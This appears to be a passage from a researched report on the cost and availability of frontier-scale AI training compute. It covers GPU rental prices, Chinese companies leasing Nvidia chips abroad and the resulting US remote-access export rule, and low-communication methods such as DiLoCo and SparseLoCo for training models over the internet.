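The same problem affects ordinary contracts. Renting 165,000 H100s at $2.95 an hour for 100 days costs $1.2 billion, but a GPU cloud that requires a one-year contract would charge $4.3 billion. Buying the chips would cost $5.8 billion at $35,000 each, which is what xAI paid for its hardware. Renting saves a lot of money only if the tenant can leave soon after the run or has a use for the remaining months. A company with customers can use those months for inference and experiments. Someone who wants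 a single model would have to sublet the cluster, as some tenants did during the 2026 shortage, or pay for idle chips.

Breakdowns also raise the cost. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. After each one, the chips go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work since then. Meta kept the lost time below 10% with 16,000 chips. If chips failed at the same rate in a cluster of 165,000, something would stop the run every 18 minutes, so the operators would need ways to continue without the broken parts. Design mistakes can be more expensive. If one forced the operators to abandon the example run halfway and start again, it would add $600 million.

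Experiments cost more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimated that the final run takes 10 to 23% of research and development compute. At that share, a $1.2 billion final run implies a total of roughly $5 billion to $12 billion. This is consistent with Epoch AI's report that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and used about half of its capacity for research and development. A buyer with a proven training recipe would need to spend far less, but few people outside the leading companies know how to train a model of this size.

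Hiring those people is another large expense. The best public breakdown is from OpenAI's leaked projections for 2022, which had $89 million for staff, about a fifth of the $416 million for computing and data. Salaries for top researchers have risen steeply since then, but so has spending on chips. Data can be almost free if a developer collects public text, or very expensive if it pays for licenses or for experts to write training problems. Storage is a minor expense for a text model. Fifteen trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which costs a few thousand dollars a month to store in the cloud, and storing the saved copies of the model costs perhaps ten times that.

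### Could the market supply 165,000 chips?

A renter with enough money still has to find available chips, and for most of 2026 there were few. By March, customers had booked all the capacity that GPU clouds expected to switch on before August or September. In November, Nvidia said on its earnings call that its cloud customers' computing capacity was fully in use and that some tenants renewing contracts for H100-generation chips were paying up to twice their old price, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Nvidia, like Musk, gains from an impression of scarcity, but other sources also report rising prices. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported that rents since January had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

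Prices have been volatile as well as high. One-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that a separate index of hourly cloud rents rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to September 7. That increase would have added more than $230 million to the cost of 400 million chip-hours. An order of this size could also push prices up by itself.

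The number of chips in the rental market is uncertain, but by Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic together were using 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all rented. The example run needs about 6% of that number. Both companies have rented much more since, so the percentage is now lower.

Even a small share of all chips can be a large share of those available to rent. If tenants hold 3 million chips on two-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, 125,000 chips come up for renewal each month, scattered over many sites. The current tenants will keep most of them if demand is strong. A buyer might collect 165,000 chips this way over several months, but they would be in dozens of separate clusters. A single training job across those clusters would depend on slow links between sites, which is the problem low-communication training is meant to address.

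A single site would avoid that problem. In spring 2026, Epoch AI's data included about fifteen sites with at least 165,000 H100-equivalents, but it listed a user for nearly all of them. To get one, a newcomer would have to replace the current tenant, persuade an owner to give up its own capacity, or order a new site and wait. A new tenant can take over an existing site quickly. Anthropic's first deal with SpaceX reached full capacity in about two months, and Google's took about four.

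The market began to loosen in late November, at least for smaller customers. Sen reports that SpaceX cut its rates for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10% in a month, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that analysts at New Street Research don't regard the SpaceX cuts as a collapse, because small customers are now paying about what Anthropic and Google already paid. It also mentions spare capacity in parts of Asia after the United States tightened its restrictions on chip shipments.

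The largest block of chips publicly on offer is SpaceX's 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic reportedly doesn't want to keep. In six months, they could perform about 2.7e26 FLOP, a little over half of the example run. More chips could become available in 2027. Anthropic executives told analysts in November that the company's SpaceX leases wouldn't continue past the middle of that year, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk disputes this and says Anthropic will probably want much more. If the executives are right, SpaceX will have to find a tenant for more than 200,000 chips at once, and a newcomer with enough money would have a real chance of renting a frontier-sized cluster.

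### Who could place the order?

A well-funded company is limited by the availability of chips. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, and Anthropic's monthly payment to SpaceX will soon exceed the rent for the example run. A large company from outside the AI industry could also afford several billion dollars, but it would lack a place in the queue, and in a tight market a GPU cloud can choose its customers. Newcomers and foreign companies aren't completely shut out. China's Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

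Money is the first limit a start-up reaches, somewhere between 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP. A 1e25 FLOP run needs 3,300 H100s and costs $23 million to $47 million in chip time. If experiments take the same share of spending that Denain and Wu found at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the total is $100 million to $200 million at the lower chip price, which the more successful start-ups can raise. At 1e26 FLOP, the same calculation gives $1 billion to $2 billion. A one-year contract for the 33,000 chips would cost about $850 million, and if the GPU cloud wanted 20% in advance, the start-up would have to pay $170 million before training began. Only a handful of start-ups have that much, and most of those already count as leading AI developers.

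A start-up's weak credit is another difficulty. The GPU cloud may have borrowed to buy the chips and will want a customer that can pay for years. A bank would rather lend against a contract with Microsoft than against one with a start-up that may have failed by 2029. A start-up with enough cash can make up for weak credit by paying more in advance.

An anonymous buyer, meaning one who doesn't tell the seller who they are, could rent far fewer chips. Only hourly services and marketplaces let customers rent without negotiating, and they offer one or a few servers at a time. Even 64 H100s, which SemiAnalysis had trouble finding, would perform only 1.9e23 FLOP in 100 days, for about $450,000. The example run is 2,600 times larger. In the same time, 512 chips, the original limit for one of Amazon's Capacity Blocks, would perform 1.5e24 FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the run.

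A buyer who wants more than a few hundred chips normally has to sign a contract, whether or not the law requires the provider to check identities. The provider and its lenders need to know whom to sue if the payments stop. Paying the full amount in advance would reduce that worry, but an unknown customer offering a billion dollars for a whole site would attract more questions than an ordinary customer.

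## What happened when Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy?

China's largest technology companies provide the best real-world test of renting under government restrictions. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, have enough money for a large cluster and the staff to use it, but US export controls have restricted their access to Nvidia's best chips since 2022. They rented chips in countries such as Malaysia and Norway instead, and this appeared to be legal until November 2026.

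### Why renting was different from buying

Under US export controls, a supplier needs a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China. The same rule covers companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). ByteDance therefore can't avoid the controls by buying the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. The United States has relaxed its policy on some older chips but still bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

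A rented chip stays in the provider's data center and remains the provider's property. The tenant sends in programs and data and gets results back. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this guidance, which cloud companies relied on for years.

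A rule from October 2023 made the position less clear. It restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Many companies assumed it wasn't. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of advanced US chips, although The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) suggests that some of those chips may have gone on to China.

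### Who rented what

The best-documented lease is small. In September 2026, the British GPU cloud Nscale filed for a stock-market listing in New York. A supporting document describes a $105 million loan for 2,304 B200s in Glomfjord, Norway, and names a contract with a customer called Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) notes that neither this document nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance. The link to ByteDance depends on reporting by the Financial Times, which identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary and said it brought in nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 revenue.

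The evidence for a much larger project in Malaysia comes mostly from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s owned by Aolani Cloud, a company founded in 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*). The equipment would cost about $2.5 billion, roughly 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani told the Journal it was then running. Aolani had reportedly leased H100s to ByteDance since February 2025. The Journal's sources also said that ByteDance was considering more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

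In October, Aolani said it had committed to about 80 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). The 36,000 B200s would need about 78 megawatts if they used as much power per chip as Colossus 2's first cluster. This makes the reported number of chips more believable, but it doesn't confirm that ByteDance is the tenant or that the chips are running.

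Oracle canceled a five-year, $7 billion contract to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns, the Financial Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources (Business Standard, *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*, 2026). Tencent has a smaller agreement with Nscale for around 6,000 GB300s at a site in Indonesia that should open in early 2027, the Financial Times reported, citing internal documents and people familiar with the deal (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*).

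Less public information is available about other companies. Alibaba is one of the largest tenants of data centers in Southeast Asia and has discussed a lease with Nscale, according to Sözcü's *100 bin yapay zeka çipine erişim planına ABD engeli*. The US government has alleged that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Neither article gives the number of chips.

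It is also unclear how much of the rented capacity went into training. The Journal's sources said ByteDance wanted the Malaysian cluster for AI research and development and to serve customers outside China, which suggests a mix of training and inference. The reports don't connect any of these leases to a particular model.

### Allegations of smuggling

Smuggling means moving restricted chips into China without a license, which was illegal throughout this period. The Information reported in late 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips that had first gone to data centers in Southeast Asia. Nothing alleged about ByteDance's leases in Norway and Malaysia amounts to smuggling, because those chips stayed in place.

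Megaspeed, a GPU cloud in Singapore, rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. US investigators suspect that it also diverted chips to China, but this remains unproven. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Bloomberg later reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026).

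If Megaspeed's rental business proves to have been real, it could have given the company a plausible reason to buy large numbers of chips. Megaspeed was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, so its orders were easy to notice.

### How close the leases came to the frontier

The table compares the leases with Colossus 2 and with the example run of 5e26 FLOP. Each B200 or GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s. The comparison assumes that a single tenant uses all the chips for one run at 35% utilization.

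| Lease | Status | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 | Time to perform 5e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Norway | In use | 2,304 | 5,800 | 0.4% | 8 years |
| Tencent, Indonesia | Due in 2027 | 6,000 | 15,000 | 1% | 3 years |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | Under consideration | 7,000 | 17,500 | 1.2% | 2.6 years |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | Planned | 36,000 | 90,000 | 6% | 6 months |
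| Tencent, Southeast Asia | Canceled | 100,000 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 7 to 17% | 2 to 5.5 months |

The last row gives a range because the type of chip is uncertain. The reported price works out to $1.60 per chip-hour, which is low even for an H100. Either Oracle was offering older chips or 100,000 was an upper limit. The chips would have been in several data centers, so Tencent couldn't have used them all for one ordinary training run.

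The Norwegian cluster could perform about 1.7e25 FLOP in 100 days, a little under half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. That is a lot of computing power, but far less than a frontier training run uses.

The Malaysian cluster would be much closer, at nearly the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024, when that was the world's largest site. It could complete the example run in about six months, just within the usual limit, so ByteDance could have rented enough chips to match the largest known run of 2025. If the growth trend holds, a frontier run a year later would be five times larger and would take the same cluster two and a half years.

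### From the diffusion rule to the November rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with different terms for different groups of countries. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

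In guidance issued the same month, BIS warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a foreign cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese customers and knew the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also advised them to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, according to The National Law Review. The warning didn't cover ordinary commercial training, so Chinese companies could keep renting.

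Some members of Congress wanted to go further. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Representative Michael Lawler, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access*. In early December, several lawmakers were trying to attach a group of chip bills to the annual military funding bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the act doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

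BIS issued a new rule without waiting for the Senate. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and from 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran, the same way. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

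BIS scores each chip by multiplying its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832. The limit is a total score of 12 million for all chips the covered companies can use at one data center or across linked ones. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed it. This is very low compared with a frontier run, since a company with 757 H100s would need 60 years to perform 5e26 FLOP. The Norwegian lease is almost seven times over the limit.

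Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS will decide each application on its merits. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, which could cover some of ByteDance's work on TikTok but not chatbot development. Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company or has a US parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The remote-access rule doesn't apply to data centers inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

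Lawyers have two main doubts about the rule. The first concerns earlier leases. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already required a license for chips in a data center where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier leases contestable. Spring accounted for well over half of Nscale's revenue, but company-wide revenue doesn't show who used most of a particular data center.

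The other doubt is whether BIS has the authority to regulate a service. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. This history might help a company that challenged the rule in court. Passing the act would largely remove the problem.

### The argument over closing remote access

The case for the rule is that export controls are meant to limit what Chinese companies can train, and the finished model is the same wherever the chips are. A model with Llama's 405 billion parameters fits on a few ordinary hard drives, so a tenant can train it in Malaysia and download it in Beijing. BIS argues that rented computing power could produce models that help China's armed forces develop weapons or conduct cyber-espionage. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, who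 made the same point about an earlier bill by accusing China of "simply renting what they can't buy". The Malaysian project supports this argument, because a ban on selling Blackwell chips to ByteDance achieves much less if ByteDance can lease 36,000 of them for its exclusive use.

Opponents can reply that leasing gives the United States more control than the alternatives. A provider can cut off a tenant, and the US government can pressure the provider, as it reportedly did with Oracle. It has no such power over a Chinese company using Huawei chips in China. Nvidia defended the Malaysian project by saying the export rules allowed cloud companies to operate outside restricted countries "by design". Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, and it warned in July that the Remote Access Security Act could materially affect its business.

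There is some evidence that Chinese companies would switch to domestic chips if they could. Senior officials in Guangdong, where Tencent has its headquarters, reportedly asked the company to support Chinese chipmakers. But Sözcü also reports that Chinese chips aren't yet good enough for training advanced models, which is one reason companies rent abroad. Closing remote access would hurt these companies now, but it would also give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers and money to improve their chips. It could also make smuggling more profitable. While renting appeared legal, a data center owner in Malaysia could earn money from Chinese customers without the risk of shipping chips to them.

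If BIS refuses nearly all license applications, it gives up the advantages of having Chinese companies as tenants. It could keep some of those advantages by approving moderate amounts of computing power and requiring providers to report how the tenants use it, without allowing a lease large enough for a frontier training run.

### Large tenants and hidden ones

A large lease involves many companies, and several of them need to know something about the tenant. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that in Norway, the lender required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and report anything unusual. Nvidia says it checks every cloud partner before supplying it. In November, CNBC reported that Nvidia had told customers it wouldn't sell to those renting more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Nvidia can apply this policy only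 if providers tell it who their customers are.

This information doesn't always reach the public. Nscale's lender signed the loan agreement in June 2025, but the Financial Times didn't report ByteDance's connection to Spring until September 2026. A government wouldn't necessarily have known sooner, because the earlier rules gave providers little reason to report a lease they considered legal.

These tenants also had little reason to hide from their providers. ByteDance believed its arrangement was lawful, so it could sign long contracts, accept monitoring and use a subsidiary that Nscale's lender could name in a loan agreement. A tenant that expected providers to refuse it would behave differently. Reporters and investigators can count only the leases they discover, so we can't estimate from the known cases how many others exist. Even a large operation can stay partly hidden. Investigators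 are still trying to establish where Megaspeed's chips went, more than two years after their inquiry began.

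## How can one model be trained on machines joined by the internet?

The obvious method is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model and averages its gradient with the others at every step. Over home connections this would take thousands of years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out the time for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each parameter's gradient takes up 32 bits, and every machine has to send roughly one full gradient and receive another, so a single update takes

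2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about 8 days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Synchronizing all of them would take about 5,000 years, not counting any arithmetic. By the same calculation, the largest model that could synchronize within ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, less than half as many as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

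Engineers have found several ways to cut this traffic, and many of them work in combination.

### Synchronizing less often

The simplest change is to let each machine update its own copy of the model many times and only occasionally average it with the others. This is called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of improving a model in small steps. The copies diverge between averages because they learn from different data, and it is hard to combine them without losing too much of what each has learned.

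DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is the best-known version for language models, and most later systems build on it. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, used the following cycle:

1. Every worker, which can be one machine or a whole cluster, starts from the same shared parameters.
2. Each worker trains alone on its own data for a fixed number of steps, usually 500. These inner steps are ordinary training.
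3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, called the outer gradient, sums up 500 steps of learning in one list of numbers.
4. The workers average their outer gradients and use the result to update the shared parameters. This outer step includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous update and gave better results than plain averaging.

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary one, but the workers exchange it once every 500 steps, so they send 500 times less data. The DeepSeek example would take about ten years instead of 5,000.

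The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, tested DiLoCo mainly with eight workers and a model of 150 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is less uncertain about the next token. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism, which combined the eight workers' data into one large update at each step, reached 15.30 with the same amount of data. When the researchers instead made eight smaller updates one after another, training took eight times as long, but perplexity fell to 14.72, below DiLoCo's. Synchronizing DiLoCo every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised its perplexity by 2.9%.

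The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million parameters, and later results were less favorable. Epoch AI cites work by Charles and colleagues in which going from one worker to eight reduced quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. This reduction grows with the number of workers, so it would matter much more in a run with thousands of them.

### Sending fewer bits

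The workers can also shrink each outer gradient before sending it, for example by quantization, which rounds every number to fewer bits. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used 8 bits instead of 32 in its 2024 run INTELLECT-1. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, used only 4, which leaves sixteen possible values for each number. They found no sign of lower quality, even in models with around a billion parameters. The workers still add the numbers at 32 bits so that rounding errors don't build up. Using 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the traffic by another factor of eight and brings the DeepSeek example down to a little over a year.

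Workers can also send only the largest changes, which is called sparsification. The largest internet run so far, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), did this with a method called SparseLoCo. It divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146.

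Discarding 98% of every update would waste much of the training, so SparseLoCo uses error feedback. Each worker stores whatever it didn't send, reduces it by 5%, and adds it to its next outer gradient. If a parameter needs many small changes in the same direction, its unsent total grows until it is among the 64 largest in its block and gets sent. Epoch AI considers the loss of quality from such methods modest so far but warns that many of them are untested at large scale or in combination.

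SparseLoCo workers synchronize every 30 steps instead of every 500, but each still uploads about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism. Downloads shrink less, because each worker fetches every other worker's update instead of a single average. For a model with 72 billion parameters, one compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so each of 20 workers downloads nearly 40 gigabytes per round.

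Lidin and colleagues write that communication took 70 seconds per round on average, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second and uploads to 110. But at those speeds, the upload alone should take more than two minutes and the downloads about ten minutes. The times would fit if the limits were really in megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster. The workers may well have spent 94.5% of their time computing, as the paper reports, but that is weak evidence of what they could have achieved on home connections.

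### Sending while computing

In the original DiLoCo, workers stop training while they synchronize. Streaming DiLoCo, the method that introduced 4-bit updates, avoids most of this waiting. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes them at different times. The total traffic stays the same, but the peak is much lower. Workers also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged version comes back a few steps later, each worker blends it with its own copy, which has changed in the meantime.

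Together with 4-bit updates, these changes cut the required bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary data parallelism needs. Douillard and colleagues simulated models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and found that links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second were enough for workers to spend 95% of their time computing, whereas ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits a second. A 1-gigabit link is still about 17 times faster than the home upload speed in Epoch AI's example, so the method is better suited to joining data centers than homes.

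The actual training experiments used two workers and models of up to 4 billion parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), by another group, reports an attempt to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the overlap but without the fragments or the 4-bit numbers. Training diverged, meaning that the model's errors grew instead of shrinking, after about 900 steps with one group of settings and 500 with another. Fragments may be necessary to keep the overlap stable. Quality also suffers if the overlap lasts more than about five steps, and on a slow link, five steps of computing cover very little of the communication time.

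### Splitting the model between machines

All these methods need a full copy of the model at every worker, which rules out most home computers. In the standard setup, each parameter takes 4 bytes, and the optimizer's running statistics take another 8. Gradients and intermediate results need more memory. At 12 bytes per parameter, an RTX 4090 gaming card with 24 gigabytes can hold a model of 2 billion parameters at most. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, needs 120 gigabytes, more than one H100 has. Covenant-72B needs 864 gigabytes, and DeepSeek-V3 would need about 8 terabytes, the memory of 335 such gaming cards.

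Memory is therefore the main reason most "internet" runs have used data-center servers. The organizers of Covenant-72B expected every participant to provide at least eight B200s. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for such a server at about $50 an hour and argues that a run is not really open if almost nobody can afford to join it. Cruz works at Macrocosmos, which is developing an alternative, but the memory arithmetic supports the argument.

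The alternative is pipeline parallelism, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers. One machine processes a small batch of tokens and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine that holds the next layers. Gradients return along the same path. Machines have to communicate for every small batch instead of once every few hundred steps, which seems to make the original problem worse.

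SWARM, a 2023 method by Ryabinin and colleagues, relies on slow connections delaying training less when the model is bigger. The data passing between layers grows with the model's width (the number of values that represent each token), while the computation within a layer grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation, so each machine has twice as long to send each number.

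Over home connections, the machines must also compress the activations. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a system that Pluralis Research built to do this and used to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The model represents each token with 5,120 numbers, which take up 20 kilobytes at 32 bits each. Without compression, a machine sending 60 megabits a second could pass on only about 370 tokens a second. Pluralis uses a technique from its earlier Protocol Models work that restricts the activations during training so that all 5,120 numbers can be reconstructed from about 51. The same connection can then pass on about 37,000 tokens a second. Macrocosmos uses its own method to get a similar reduction, by a factor of 64.

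In Agora, the model has seven stages, and several machines hold copies of each stage. A coordinating program called a trainer sends each small batch through one machine per stage. It gives more work to faster machines and skips those that have stopped responding. Machines with the same stage periodically average a small fraction of their parameters in the background to keep their copies similar.

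The main drawbacks of splitting a model are slower training and added complexity. Each batch has to make a round trip between the trainer and a machine at every stage, so more stages mean more delay. The trainers keep many batches in progress at once so that work continues during the delay. Avraham and colleagues report that the final quality of Pluralis-8B was close to that of a comparison model trained in the ordinary way.

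### Slow, missing and dishonest machines

In ordinary training, one broken chip can stop the whole run, and machines in private homes would drop out far more often than those in a data center. Early versions of DiLoCo had a similar weakness, because every worker had to reach the synchronization point before any could continue.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A central program collects model fragments from the learners that are ready and waits briefly for others. It then averages the fragments, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data, and sends the result back. If a learner breaks down, the rest keep training and it can catch up later.

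The researchers simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work. With ordinary data parallelism, the figure was 58%, even though the system could remove broken groups of chips and continue. Models of 5 billion parameters performed almost the same on text tests, with average scores of 69.8 for the new method and 69.7 for the old one.

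In a test with learners of different speeds, the average text score dropped from 54.4 to 51.4 when the central program went ahead with whichever learner finished first instead of waiting briefly for more. With the wait, the score was 55.3. These experiments ran on Google's own chips in data centers, so they show that the method copes with failures but not that it would work over home connections.

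An open run also has to deal with participants who cheat. Macrocosmos launched an open run in June 2025 to train a model of 15 billion parameters, but it collapsed almost immediately from overload and attacks, according to Cruz. Covenant-72B rewarded participants through a cryptocurrency network called Bittensor, which gave them a reason to submit fake or copied work. A checking program therefore measured the model's errors on a small sample of data before and after applying a participant's update. Participants got a negative score if their update helped more on random data than on the data they were supposed to have used. The program also scaled each update so that no single participant could dominate the average.

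Anyone may apply to join a Pluralis training run, but the run depends on a central admission service. The service checks that each machine is fast enough and runs an unmodified copy of the software, then assigns it to a stage.

### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most machines only have to run the model. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralized run of this kind as of late 2025. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems, and other machines used those attempts to improve the model. Prime Intellect started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, so another company had already done the pretraining.

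INTELLECT-2 was asynchronous, meaning that nodes kept writing attempts with the old parameters while new ones were on their way. In such systems, the version writing the attempts is often two to five updates behind. Attempts by an older version are a less exact guide to how to improve the current one, so developers keep the delay short.

According to Epoch AI, the nodes that wrote attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. One reason is that INTELLECT-2 threw away any group of attempts that all received the same score, since identical scores gave no indication of which attempts were better. When the nodes write more attempts per update, they communicate less often.

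The nodes also have to download new parameters. At 16 bits each, 32 billion parameters come to 64 gigabytes, which takes more than two hours to download at 60 megabits a second and doesn't fit in a gaming card's memory. So reinforcement learning avoids the exchange of gradients between hundreds of machines but still favors participants with fast connections and plenty of memory. Prime Intellect trained the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralized cluster.

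### What developers have trained so far

The table lists the main pretraining runs. The training compute figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI, and the others are calculated with the 6ND rule.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | Up to 14 approved nodes with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | Approved participants only |
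| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | About 17 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6e22 | 330 nodes, mostly consumer cards, plus cloud machines |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6e20 | 48 single A100s in five US data centers |

INTELLECT-1 used only basic methods, namely DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates. Its nodes worked for about 38 minutes between synchronizations. Each synchronization took about 7 minutes according to Epoch AI, or 8.3 minutes in the largest configuration according to Lidin and colleagues, so the chips were idle for 15 to 18% of the time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute. If so, training over the internet reduced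 the model's quality only slightly. INTELLECT-1 was still weak, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns 25%.

Consilience 40B had almost five times as much training compute but scored 24.2% on the same test, no better than guessing. Nous Research trained it with its own method, DeMo, which synchronizes at every step but sends the largest changes first and saves up the small ones. DeMo wasn't necessarily the cause of the low score, since the data and other choices also differed. Lidin and colleagues measured the score by testing the version from the project's first run, for comparison with their own model.

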